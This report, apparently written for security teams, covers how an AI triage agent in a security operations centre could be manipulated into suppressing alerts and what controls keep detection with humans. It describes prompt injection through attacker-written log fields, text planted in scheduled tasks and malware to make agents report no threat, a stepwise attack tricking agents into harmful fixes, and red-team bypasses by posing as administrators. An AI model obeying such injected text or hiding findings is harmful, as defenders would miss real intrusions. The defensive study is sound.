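# Designing security operations so that a compromised AI system cannot silently disable detection

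## Security operations and the AI systems now used in them

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that monitor an organisation's computers and networks for intrusions and respond to any they find. It works from telemetry, the records that machines, networks and applications send it, and especially from alerts, which software issues when something in those records resembles an attack. Most alerts are harmless. Security teams have recently handed much of the reading and sorting to AI systems, mainly large language models (LLMs), and some of these systems close alerts that no person ever sees. An intruder who manipulates or takes over such a system could hide an attack from the whole team. The design problem is to ensure that a human still learns of the attack.

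### One alert from start to finish

Hubbard, writing for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, divides the work of any security operations centre (SOC) into five stages: collecting data, detecting threats in it, triaging the alerts, investigating the important ones and responding to real threats. An everyday alert at a large university shows how these stages connect. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the university's SOC after a field study of about fourteen months, during which two of the researchers worked regular shifts as analysts.

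A laptop on the campus network opens an encrypted connection to a tunnelling service, which lets people outside the network reach a program on that laptop. A network monitor can't read the content of the connection, but it records the destination's domain name, which is sent in clear text during the opening handshake. In a typical SOC, that record goes to the SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects telemetry and raises alerts from it. One of the SIEM's detection rules contains a pattern that matches the domain name, so an alert appears in the queue.

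Alerts also come from EDR (endpoint detection and response), which is sensor software on individual computers. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 86 per cent of the SOC staff surveyed said endpoint alerts trigger a response from their team, 78 per cent named automated SIEM alerts and 77 per cent named reports from users. Threat hunting, in which analysts search for intruders without waiting for an alert, was named by 63 per cent.

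The next step is triage, in which an analyst decides whether to close an alert as harmless or pass it on for investigation. At the university, the analyst first checks the outside address against reputation services, then searches the SIEM for the internal address that made the connection. A table of address leases shows which device held that address at the time, and a device register gives the owner. Each lookup needs the answer from the one before, and Banstola and colleagues found that analysts spent most of their time copying values between browser tabs and very little on the judgement itself. The analyst closes the ticket for the tunnel alert because students run their own devices and often have ordinary reasons to set up a tunnel, which none of the tools had on record.

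If the laptop had belonged to someone in the payroll office, the analyst might well have escalated the alert by passing it to a colleague for investigation. The colleague would work out what else the machine had done and which accounts it had accessed. If the intrusion is real, the team responds by cutting the machine off from the network, disabling an account or blocking an address.

Security teams receive more alerts than they can investigate. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, says that enterprises receive more than 3,000 alerts a day and that in many organisations nearly half go uninvestigated. Alerts went unread before AI was introduced, so to judge an AI that closes alerts fairly, we have to compare it with human teams that never finish the queue.

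### Where AI sits, and what it does alone

Crowley's survey, which had 444 qualified responses according to the SANS Institute, found that 79 per cent of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36 per cent had made them part of a defined workflow. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey for the vendor Prophet Security in which 40 per cent of teams ran AI in their SOC. An analyst who pastes a log line into a chatbot still makes the decision herself. The more serious case is a primary AI, a system that does most of the triage and may also propose or carry out responses.

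Deployments differ in how much they leave to AI, and the university's system is at the cautious end. It is an agent, meaning an LLM that works in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next call. Banstola and colleagues gave it a fixed set of read-only functions, so a bad run can waste an investigation but cannot change anything else. It drafts a report, and a human closes the ticket. Over 108 tickets, the analysts used some or all of the draft text in 91 per cent of cases but agreed with the verdict in only 67 per cent, and they struck out the proposed action on 34 tickets. They were clearly judging the drafts for themselves, but they were experienced volunteers who chose which tickets to bring. In all seven outright conflicts, the AI had called an alert malicious and the analyst called it benign. No analyst changed a benign verdict to malicious, so the study does not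 show how well people catch the error that would let an intruder through.

Microsoft documents a commercial product, the Security Alert Triage Agent, that starts automatically when a relevant alert appears. The agent assigns the alert to itself, gathers evidence and reaches a verdict. If the verdict is "malicious", the incident stays open for an analyst. If it is "false alarm", the agent marks the alert as a false positive and resolves it. A written explanation is recorded in both cases, but only a malicious verdict requires a person to act.

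Microsoft made this agent generally available for suspicious emails that users report. *Security Copilot in Defender* (2026), a post on the company's Defender blog, announced a preview in March that extended it to identity and cloud alerts. The agent may close cloud alerts about attacks on detection itself, including those for possible log tampering, the disabling of security tools and the suspicious termination of a security process.

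Google's product follows much the same pattern. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes an agent that runs and refines its own searches, decides whether an alert is a true or false positive and explains why. Customers can build the agent into automated workflows, and Google Cloud says its verdicts can help automate closing alerts. According to Google's own figures, reported in TechInformed's *Google’s SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*, the agent has investigated more than 5 million alerts and cut a typical manual analysis from 30 minutes to one. These figures don't show how many of the verdicts were right.

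The other stages also use AI. Another Google Cloud agent writes new detection rules and tests them on synthetic events, so a model is involved before any alert. After an alert, Microsoft's assistant summarises incidents, recommends responses and drafts reports. Even summarising, which seems the mildest of these uses, can hide part of an intrusion, because an analyst who reads only the summary does not see what the model leaves out.

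Vendors and customers are warier of letting AI respond to attacks. Google Cloud's *Agentic defense with Google Security Operations* keeps analysts in control of "critical, high-impact actions". In Darktrace's *Cybersecurity Operations*, a vendor's survey, 74 per cent of security professionals were limiting what AI may do on its own until its outputs are easier to explain. There is still disagreement over how much autonomy the speed of modern attacks justifies. This caution applies mainly to visible, disruptive actions, such as taking a server offline. Closing an alert disrupts nobody, so it is the decision that products most readily leave to AI alone, but it is also the one most useful to an intruder who wants to stay hidden.

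Some developers are working to widen that freedom under a safeguard. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) present a triage agent, evaluated in an industrial SOC, that revises its own rules to close more false positives automatically. They accept a revision only if recall on high-risk alerts stays at 1.0, meaning the agent misses none of the high-risk alerts in their tuning set. This constraint is sensible and stricter than what most human queues achieve, but it doesn't cover new alerts that an attacker composes afterwards.

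### Text that a model takes for an instruction

Indirect prompt injection occurs when someone places text in data that a language model will read, and the model treats that text as an instruction. For example, suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarise a baker's web page containing a bread recipe, and the baker has added a line asking any AI that reads the page to answer in rhyme. The assistant writes the summary in rhyme, although the user didn't ask for that, because the model received the user's request and the baker's page as one run of text and had no dependable way to tell them apart.

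A SOC routinely collects text written by outsiders, whereas a web assistant encounters malicious text only if it opens the wrong page. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists the log fields that an outsider writes: the requested URL, the browser's user-agent string, the body of a web request, the domain names a machine looks up, and the username in a failed login. The defender's software supplies the timestamp and the name of the detection rule, but much of the useful information in a log entry comes from the outsider.

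Pandey and Bhujang describe three ways in which injection through logs differs from injection through documents and web pages. The attacker can deliver text effortlessly, because the defender logs the traffic by design. The defender cannot assume that the inputs are friendly, because the log is meant to record hostile activity. The same request can also contain both the intrusion attempt and text meant to make it look harmless. The attacker in their model can only send traffic to a public server, and has no password or foothold in the network. The AI has no tools and only labels, summarises or recommends, but a wrong label is enough to delay the response. In their tests on one small model, some kinds of injected text never worked and others worked most of the time.

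Attackers have always tried to mislead human analysts too, using file names and domains that look routine. But an analyst who finds a username containing an order to close the alert will take it as proof that something is wrong, while a model may obey it. Wording that works once may also work on every alert the same model reads, whereas a tired analyst's mistake on one shift is little reason to expect the same mistake on the next.

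In *Poisoning the SOC*, a Salesforce poster at the hacker conference DEF CON 34, Seymour extends the point to agents at every stage of the work. He names four effects: suppressed detections, decoy investigations that waste effort, analysis that cannot finish, and tool calls that the attacker directs. Research on triage has lagged. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu and Ozawa (2026) reviewed 119 records from 2015 to 2026 and found persistent gaps in adversarial robustness, or how well these systems withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) still describes the use of LLM agents for first-line triage as largely underexplored, even when no attacker targets the agent.

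### What "compromised" and "silent" mean

An AI system is compromised when it no longer serves the defender. Attackers can cause this by injecting text, stealing credentials, or tampering with the model, its standing instructions, its stored memory or its tools. An agent logs in to the SIEM and other systems with keys or tokens, so a thief who holds them can close alerts in the agent's name without touching the model. A fault in the system itself can also compromise it, without any attacker. On one of the university's tickets, the agent named a suspicious subdomain that appeared neither in the alert nor in any tool result. Nothing in the draft distinguished the invented name from a real finding, and the analyst caught it only by asking where it had come from.

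These causes have so little in common that each needs its own defense. Filtering suspicious text out of logs does not stop an attacker from using a stolen token, and better key storage does not keep a model from making things up. A SOC that guards against one cause at a time will always be exposed to others, which is a reason to design for the result, whatever the cause.

The goal is to prevent suppression, which is any outcome in which a real attack produces no alert that a human sees. This includes cases where the alert remains in the database, closed with an explanation, but nobody reads it. A compromised AI that takes the wrong server offline also does damage, but people report the problem within minutes. Preventing suppression is therefore a narrower task than making an AI system secure, and it may be achievable even where full security is not.

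### The joint guidance of May 2026

*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (Australian Signals Directorate et al., 2026) gives guidance on the general use of LLM-based agents in government, critical infrastructure and industry. The Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA (2026) announced the guidance on 30 April and CISA (2026) on 1 May.

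The agencies sort the risks into five groups:

- **Privilege:** an agent with more access than it needs makes any single compromise worse.
- **Design and configuration:** the set-up is insecure, for instance because the system checks permissions once at start-up and never again.
- **Behaviour:** the agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, such as switching off security updates to keep a server's uptime high.
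- **Structure:** agents, tools and outside data depend on one another, so a failure in one spreads to the rest.
- **Accountability:** people cannot easily trace which component caused an action, or why.

One of their scenarios resembles the problem a SOC faces. An insider asks a software-patching agent to clean up the firewall logs along with its normal work, and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it.

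The agencies advise organisations to use agentic AI only "for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", to extend its use step by step, and to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency. They argue more from constructed scenarios than from measured failure rates, so their advice is a precaution, which is reasonable while measurements are scarce.

SOC work fits the agencies' advice badly. Microsoft's agent needs permission to read the content of emails to triage phishing reports. The university ran its model on a machine inside the SOC so that internal addresses and people's identities would not leave the network. Because nearly every alert is harmless, closing one carries little risk when alerts arise by chance, but not when an attacker has chosen which alert the AI will get wrong. On a strict reading, then, a SOC that lets an AI close alerts by itself is already outside the agencies'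 advice, and the products described above are sold for that purpose.

### An illustrative organisation

An invented organisation makes the costs of different designs comparable. All its figures are illustrative.

| Quantity, per day | Illustrative value |
| --- | --- |
| Log lines collected | 50 million (100 GB) |
| Alerts raised | 2,000 |
| Alerts the AI closes | 1,800 |
| Alerts the AI escalates to a human | 200 |
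| Human time per alert | 10 minutes |
| Analyst work on escalated alerts | about 33 hours |

An organisation with 2,000 alerts a day is large. Kohgadai's median is roughly 100, while Fuchs writes of 3,000 and more. Ten minutes per alert is in line with the university's figures. Analysts there estimated that a routine ticket took 8 to 20 minutes by hand, and with the AI's help they took a median of 11.5 minutes, including interruptions. Ten minutes may be too low for harder cases. If the 200 escalated alerts each took half an hour, which Google treats as typical, they would need 100 hours. The 90 per cent share of alerts that the AI closes is an assumption.

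Reading the 200 escalated alerts takes about 33 hours a day, or a little over four eight-hour shifts. Without the AI, people would need about 333 hours a day to read all 2,000 alerts, or about 42 shifts, which few organisations would pay for. Organisations buy the system to save those 300 hours, so nobody is going to read the 1,800 closed alerts routinely. If the AI wrongly closes one alert about a real intrusion, the daily totals change only from 1,800 closed and 200 escalated to 1,801 and 199.

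## Listing the ways an AI system could silence an alert

The design work starts with a list of the ways an AI system could suppress an alert, because a security team can't block a route that nobody has written down. The team records what each AI component reads, what it can change and who would notice if it failed.

### Building the list

The list should cover more than the agent that triages alerts. A model may also write detection rules, summarise incidents, score files inside the EDR sensor or use access to the SIEM to answer analysts' questions. Each of these uses gets its own row, including any that a vendor added in an update.

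The team records what a component reads field by field, noting who writes each field. Cloud logs add several fields to the web-traffic ones described earlier. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that whoever requests or writes a stored object chooses its name, and that the cloud provider copies the name into the log word for word. Decoys, which are fake resources that no legitimate user has a reason to touch, make this worse, because an intruder can write any text to a decoy that accepts uploads and expect a defender to read it. The output of other AI agents also counts as input. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that a compromise of one agent can spread to another that fully trusts it.

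Some of what outsiders write never reaches a model, because software along the way shortens, re-encodes or drops it, so testing is the only way to learn what gets through. For the DEF CON 34 study, Seymour tested a working enterprise system, first cataloguing the attacker-written fields that survive into a production SIEM and then checking whether text planted in each field reached the agents and changed what they did. Of the studies, this is the closest to real operating conditions, but the published abstract gives no success rates, so for now its method is more useful than its results. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues automated a similar check for web applications in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (2026). Their tool sends a harmless marker word through every public entry point it can find, then searches the stored telemetry for that word. On three test applications, it found 84, 12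 and 132 kinds of entry that an outsider can write into.

A component can change whatever its credentials permit, which may be more than the product description suggests. An agent with a command shell can change anything the shell's account can change. The team should also list minor permissions, such as those to close an alert, lower its severity, or add to an exclusion list (the files, addresses or programs that a security tool ignores).

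The last column, who would notice, is the hardest to fill in honestly. A good answer names a person and a signal that reaches that person without passing through the component. Keeping audit logs is not enough. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker acts through a trusted agent's identity, and the audit logs look legitimate, which delays discovery.

For the illustrative organisation, the list might look like this. The components and their permissions are invented.

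| AI component | Reads | Can change | Who would notice a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-writing assistant | Threat reports, past alerts | Detection rules | The engineer who reviews rule changes, if anyone does |
| Triage agent (the primary AI) | Alerts, log lines, reported emails | Alert status, exclusion list | Nobody, if it closes a real attack |
| Incident summariser | Escalated alerts, the triage agent's notes | The text an analyst reads first | The analyst, if she opens the original records |
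| Response agent | The triage agent's verdicts | Network access, accounts, sensor settings | Users, if it cuts them off; nobody, if it weakens a sensor |

The team then traces an imagined attack from the first log line to the analyst's screen and asks at each step what could stop the alert from arriving. There are five possibilities to check.

### A wrong verdict

The triage agent can silence an alert by reading the evidence and classifying the attack as harmless. Pandey and Bhujang produced this result in up to 68 per cent of cases in laboratory tests that used synthetic logs and one small model.

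In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at Black Hat Asia 2026, Nakajima demonstrated the same failure in digital forensics, the examination of machines after a suspected break-in. He connected an AI agent to Velociraptor, a tool that collects evidence from many computers and can run commands on them, and had the agent look for signs that an intruder had set up continuing access to a Windows machine. The intruder had created a scheduled task, an ordinary way to run a program every day, and had put text in its settings that made it hard for the agent to tell the tool's data from the agent's instructions. The agent read the task and reported that it had found no threat. In a second version, the agent encountered the text in a web server's reply while looking up a suspicious connection.

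Nakajima then measured how often the hiding worked, using four models and four wordings of the analyst's request, with 50 trials for each pairing. When the request specified fixed steps and a fixed answer format, three of the models never hid the task and the fourth, gpt-oss-120B, hid it in six of 50 trials (12 per cent). Nakajima's summary that the fixed format cuts success to about zero across models is therefore a little generous. When the analyst casually asked for a quick look, the rates for the four models were 74, 98, 88 and 0 per cent. Changing only the wording of the request could move the same model from 0 to 100 per cent, so teams should distrust any single figure for how well a model resists injection. All four models date from 2025, and he ran everything in an isolated environment, so these are demonstrations and laboratory measurements.

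In testing, limiting the agent to an investigator role with fewer permissions stopped the attacks that made it run commands or move to other machines. It did not stop the attacks that made the agent hide what it found, because an agent needs no special permissions to report that it found nothing.

Attackers have tried this outside the laboratory too. Nakajima cites a malware sample that the security firm Check Point described in 2025. It contained instructions for any AI reading it to report that there was no malware. Nakajima doesn't claim that this worked.

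### A summary that leaves out the attack

Here the alert reaches a person, but the text they read first omits the intrusion or makes it sound routine. Pandey and Bhujang's highest laboratory figure, 96 per cent, was for summaries that left out the attack, played it down or concluded that the activity was harmless. Nakajima cites a demonstration by the security firm Sygnia in which comments in a malicious script caused an AI summary shown to SOC staff to omit a well-known password-stealing tool.

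A summary can also misdirect the analyst. In another of Nakajima's demonstrations, the agent called a legitimate browser-update task malicious and invented reasons. An analyst who spends time on that task may never get to the malicious one, or may close the case after dealing with the legitimate one.

Whether a false summary counts as suppressing an alert depends on whether the analyst checks the original records. If she opens them for every escalated alert, the false summary wastes some of her time. If she has 200 alerts and ten minutes for each, she will often rely on the summary, since it is meant to save her that reading. There seems to be no good measurement of how often analysts open the records when they have a summary, which matters more here than the model's error rate.

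### A change to rules, sensors or logs

A verdict affects one alert, whereas a new exclusion can prevent a whole class of alerts from appearing. The nearest experimental evidence comes from IT operations, where teams use AI agents to diagnose and repair failing services, a practice called AIOps. Pasquini and colleagues carried out what they describe as the first security analysis of AIOps.

Their attacker has no password and knows nothing about the inside of the system. He can only send requests to a public website. The attack runs as follows:

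1. He sends malformed requests, which cause errors. The application logs each error together with part of the request.
2. The text in those requests gives a believable but false cause for the errors and names a remedy.
3. The errors pile up. In the experiments, more than 100 in a minute raised an alert, and the alert started the agent.
4. The agent searches the telemetry for a cause, finds the attacker's explanation and recommends his remedy, or applies it if it has the rights.

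The researchers tested three harmful remedies: adding the attacker's own source of software, going back to a version with known security holes, and weakening a security setting. They combined these with three applications, two kinds of agent and two models, and ran each combination five times, for 180 trials. The agent adopted the attacker's remedy in 90 per cent of them. The attack succeeded in 96 per cent of trials with GPT-4o and 84 per cent with the newer GPT-4.1. Another model judged whether each remedy matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgements they checked by hand.

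They also tried ten ordinary prompt injections, which order a model to drop its task, on the set-up that had been easiest to attack. None worked, and in more than half of the runs the agent recognised the text as malicious. The agents resisted direct orders but accepted text that read like a diagnosis, which is what they were looking for. Commercial injection detectors missed that text too. In one run, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server, which the attacker had not supplied, and added it to the false explanation. That detail would have made the report more convincing to a human reviewer.

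This laboratory result concerns harmful repairs. Nobody in the study tried to silence an alert, so it bears on detection only by analogy. An agent that downgrades a web server after reading a log entry that gives the server's version as the cause of a problem might also switch off a sensor after reading one that gives the sensor as the cause of an outage. I think it is probably a mistake to leave this possibility untested, but the possibility is an inference, and both models are now old. The researchers' own filter, which replaces outsiders' text with neutral labels, stopped every attack when they repeated the trials.

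The nearest example of an AI system changing the logs themselves is the agencies' hypothetical scenario of the patching agent that deletes firewall logs. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks for the deletion, and the agent can carry it out because it has write access to the whole file system, which patching seemed to need. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a program with many rights that acts for someone with few. The scenario doesn't require a clever attack or an unusual model.

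### An AI that is overloaded or refuses the evidence

A model may also give no verdict. Most commercial models decline some requests, such as those for help with weapons, and an attacker can exploit this by putting such a request next to his malicious code.

The criminal group that Google tracks as UNC6780, and others call TeamPCP, specialises in poisoning software that developers download and build into their own products. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), some of its malware contained extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons, probably so that an AI security scanner would refuse the file and never examine the code beneath. SecurityBrief, reporting on the same Google research, describes text meant to make scanners fail or skip the analysis. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* adds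 that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, dealt with intrusions linked to the group and lists injection against AI scanners among its techniques.

These were real attacks on real security tools, so this route has the strongest evidence of intent among the five. The three accounts do not show whether any scanner refused a file. The targets were also scanners that check software, not agents that triage alerts, though both use the same kind of model.

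Overload can stop an AI system from processing alerts even if it never refuses to. The agencies describe "sponge" attacks, in which inputs make a system use so much computing time or memory that it can't keep up, and Seymour's study examined denial of analysis, among other effects. Overload can also happen without an attacker. In a case from Mandiant's report, an accounting agent got stuck in a loop, made more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour and disrupted live business transactions. A triage agent stuck in the same way would leave the alerts in its queue unread.

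How the surrounding software handles a missing verdict matters most. A refusal silences the alert if the software treats "no verdict" as "nothing found". Sending every missing verdict to a person is the better design, because the refusal then draws attention to the attack. But it gives analysts more to read, and an attacker can add to that load. Suppose 1 per cent of the illustrative organisation's 2,000 daily alerts normally come back without a verdict. Those 20 alerts take a little over three hours to read. An attacker who provokes 600 more refusals adds 100 hours, three times the analysts' usual load, and can hide the real intrusion among them. The software therefore also needs to group refusals that share a source or a text, so that a person sees one strange event with 600 copies.

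### Telemetry that stops arriving

An AI can't triage an alert that no tool raised. If an intruder stops a sensor, breaks the connection that carries its records, or builds malware that the sensor misses, the AI receives no alert from that machine, just as it would if nothing were wrong.

Attackers work hard on this route. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) describes a test laboratory that the security firm Sophos traced to an active ransomware group. The group ran virtual machines with Sophos and CrowdStrike products installed, and used AI agents to read security research, run experiments against the products and report what worked. The investigation began when an unusual machine in a customer's environment triggered alerts about malicious files from a testing directory, so Sophos's product was still catching some of the group's work.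 The group used its own AI agents against detection, rather than compromising an AI system that belonged to a defender.

Research on defending AI agents contains little about missing data. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that should withstand an attacker who distorts its telemetry within limits. The paper assumes, among other things, that the attacker can't block every sensor at once and that at least one trustworthy source stays visible. The security guarantees hold only under the stated assumptions, which are reasonable for a large network with many sensors but less so for a single laptop or a cloud account with one log.

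*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends comparing the number of events a source sends with the number that arrive, since a gap may mean loss or tampering. This is only a partial answer, because an intruder who controls the source can also falsify its count. A separate timer catches cruder cases by raising an alarm when a machine that normally reports every few minutes stops reporting. Neither method needs a language model, and it is better if neither uses one.

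### What an AI with legitimate rights adds

Attackers were disabling security tools long before there was any AI to manipulate. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of attackers' methods called ATT&CK. An older entry, *Impair Defenses*, already covered interference with firewalls, antivirus software, detection tools and the systems that gather and analyse events. Version 19 split the defence evasion category into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE's April *Updates* (2026). Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) explains that under Stealth, the tools keep running but fail to detect the attack. Defense Impairment covers disabling tools, deleting logs and changing how systems record events. Most of the old entry now sits under a technique called Disable or Modify Tools, according to D3 Security's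 *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*. The current version, 20, dated 13 October 2026, adds techniques that involve AI, according to MITRE's October *Updates*.

A manipulated AI doesn't fit neatly into either Stealth or Defense Impairment. A wrong verdict from the AI resembles Stealth because every tool is still running. Adding an exclusion is Defense Impairment, but it looks like routine maintenance.

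The older methods usually require the intruder to get onto a machine and gain administrator rights, and stopping a sensor can then raise an alert. An AI with legitimate rights removes some of these obstacles. Pasquini's attacker started with only access to a public website. The agent's actions appear under a trusted name, often with a plausible written reason, and a single agent may have authority over every sensor in the organisation. Mandiant's testers persuaded a company's internal AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test. Without breaking any access rule, the assistant copied confidential code to an outside account that the testers controlled, on a site the company had approved.

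An intruder can also combine the two methods by stopping a sensor by conventional means and leaving the AI to close the resulting alert. Microsoft's triage agent already has the authority to close cloud alerts.

The third route may deserve less worry because the direct methods work well, attackers know them, and many organisations have no AI agent worth manipulating. An AI that can only read and report does not help an intruder change a sensor. The danger the third route adds therefore depends almost entirely on the AI's permissions, which the organisation chooses.

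There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone using a defender's AI to switch off detection in a live network. UNC6780's planted text comes closest in method. TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch* treats the Hugging Face intrusion as a turning point, but in that case the AI carried out the attack. The lack of cases is weak reassurance, because agents that close alerts on their own are new and a victim of successful suppression may not know it happened. It is still a reason for a team to weigh this threat against the direct methods, which it certainly faces, and to prefer controls that work against both.

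### The five routes at the illustrative organisation

The table applies the five routes to the invented organisation. All the figures are illustrative.

| Route | What happens | What the staff see without a control | Control that answers it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong verdict | The triage agent closes an alert about a stolen administrator password | 1,801 closed and 199 escalated, instead of 1,800 and 200 | The most serious detection rules also alert a person directly, whatever the AI decides |
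| Summary that omits the attack | One of the 200 escalated alerts reads like a failed login by a forgetful employee | An analyst closes it in two minutes | The screen shows the rule's name, its original severity and the raw record beside the summary |
| Change to rules, sensors or logs | The triage agent excludes a "noisy" server that raises 40 alerts a day | 1,960 alerts instead of 2,000 | The AI may only propose changes; a named person approves them, and logs go to a store the AI can't alter |
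| Overload or refusal | The triage agent returns no verdict on a malicious file | Nothing, if the software counts a missing verdict as harmless | Ordinary software escalates any alert without a verdict after 15 minutes and groups near-identical ones |
| Telemetry that stops arriving | A file server that sends 500,000 log lines a day goes silent | 49.5 million lines instead of 50 million, a fall of 1 per cent | A timer outside the AI alerts a person when an important source has been silent for 10 minutes |

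## Deciding what the AI may do without asking

The team sets the AI's permissions by going through every action it could take and deciding whether the AI may take that action alone, only with a person's approval, or never. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies want designers or operators to make these decisions, never the agent itself.

### Two questions for each action

One criterion is whether someone can undo the action. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for a SOC agent, lets the agent isolate an email or cut off a live session alone, but requires a person to authorise wiping data or destroying a credential. The agent must also attach a script to each proposed action that lets an analyst reverse it with one click. Before any containment measure, the agent tries the command on a simulated copy of the network, to avoid mistakes such as cutting off the only working DNS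 server. However, the agent writes the reversal script itself, and a manipulated agent could write a useless one, so it would be safer to have ordinary software generate the script.

The other question is whether the action reduces what defenders can see. MITRE describes Defense Impairment as breaking security tools so that defenders "can't see or trust what's happening", and this is a fair test for an AI's actions too. MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) records that the intruder group Agrius tried to change EDR services so that they would not start when a machine rebooted. An AI agent with permission to change those services could do this for an intruder.

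Whether an action can be undone and whether anyone would notice it are questions that belong together, because people undo only the mistakes they notice. An analyst can reopen a closed alert in seconds, but she has no reason to look at it. She can delete an exclusion just as easily, but that does not bring back the alerts it prevented. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells companies to ask which outcomes are irreversible and which would be hard to detect afterwards. For an agent that closes alerts, an intrusion nobody investigates is the "maximum completed effect", which the paper defines as the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision.

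### Ten actions, sorted

The table sorts ten actions for the illustrative organisation. The limits in it are invented.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Does it reduce what defenders see? | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add a note to an alert | Yes | No, though a false note can mislead | Alone |
| Search the logs | Nothing to undo, unless data leaks | No | Alone |
| Raise an alert's severity | Yes | No | Alone |
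| Quarantine a reported email | Yes | No | Alone |
| Cut a laptop off from the network | Yes | Only if the sensor loses its connection too | Alone, up to 5 an hour |
| Disable a user's account | Yes | Only if the account belongs to an analyst | With approval |
| Close an alert as harmless | Yes, if someone notices | Yes | Alone for routine alerts, with approval for protected kinds |
| Add an exclusion | Only for future alerts | Yes | With approval, for 7 days |
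| Edit a detection rule | Only for future alerts | It can | With approval |
| Delete logs or stop a sensor | Not the lost records | Yes | Never |

Most rows of the table follow the rule that the AI may act alone if the action is reversible and hides nothing. Disabling an account needs approval because a manipulated agent could lock the analysts out during an attack. The agencies would hold each request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The table is stricter because a triage agent has no need to delete logs.

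Under the general rule, the AI would need approval to close any alert, but approving 1,800 closures a day at one minute each would take 30 hours. That is almost as long as the analysts already spend on escalated alerts, and a minute allows little checking. The organisation therefore lets the AI close alerts without asking, except for protected kinds such as those about log tampering, stopped sensors, administrator accounts and the AI system itself. If 60 of the 1,800 alerts are protected, analysts need another ten hours a day to read them properly. Microsoft's agent, by contrast, may close cloud alerts about log tampering and disabled security tools.

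### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick check on the whole set of permissions. It concerns three properties of an agent:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three abilities within one session: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should run only with human approval or another reliable check. In Meta's example, a spam email tells an email assistant to forward its owner's private messages. The theft works only if the assistant can read the spam, open the private messages and send mail, so removing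 any one of these abilities stops it.

A triage agent that closes alerts has all three properties. It reads text that attackers wrote, it searches internal records, and closing an alert changes the state of the SIEM. The team can remove one property, but each choice costs something:

- Without A, the agent would read only what the defender's own software writes, such as timestamps and rule names, and would miss most of the evidence.
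- Without B, it couldn't look up who owns a machine, so a student's laptop and a payroll clerk's would look the same.
- Without C, it would recommend a verdict and a person would close the alert. The university's agent works this way, and it gives up much of the time that a SOC buys such a system to save.

Even an agent that satisfies the Rule of Two can suppress an alert, so the rule is better for identifying agents with too much power than for showing that a weaker one is safe. Meta says the rule is not sufficient protection against "lower consequence outcomes" of injection, such as misinformation in the agent's response. In a SOC, a false report that an alert is harmless may be the most serious outcome. An agent without property C can still give that report to an analyst, who may believe it and close the alert.

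### Enforcing the decisions outside the model

Written instructions to the model can't enforce the table, because an attacker's text may override them. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes six months of work by the company's red team, which tests systems by attacking them. The agents that the team managed to exploit usually had some of the same four faults:

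- Nothing restricted who could use the agent.
- Its tools could run arbitrary code.
- Nothing limited its outgoing network connections.
- Passwords and keys were available to it in plain text.

The most common safeguard the team met was a standing instruction to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model judging inputs or outputs. The testers regularly got past both by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging the system, or by raising their demands gradually over a conversation. They also asked for ordinary tasks, such as installing a software package, that ran the testers' code as a side effect.

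Controls that the model couldn't influence worked better. Agents that answered only authorised users were much harder to test, and limits on outgoing connections slowed the team down. NVIDIA's post gives no success rates and recommends the company's own software for isolating agents. Most of the agents were chat assistants, so an attacker could try again after a refusal, whereas someone who can only write to a log rarely sees the reply. The results therefore don't show how often attacks on a triage agent would succeed, but they are good evidence against relying on a model to restrict its own behaviour.

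NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* describes the alternative as "Above proposes; below decides." The agent requests an action, and software that the agent can't alter or bypass allows or refuses the request. The post notes that the approved policy can still be wrong, so the software would enforce any mistake in the sorting table.

The principle is least privilege, which means giving each component only the access its task requires. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains why this is difficult with LLM agents. The developer of a conventional program knows what the program does and can write a policy to match. An LLM can do many jobs, and the person assigning them may know nothing about security, so agents typically have access to every tool, even those they don't need. A triage agent should be an easier case, because it does much the same job all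 day and a security team configures it.

#### Separate identities

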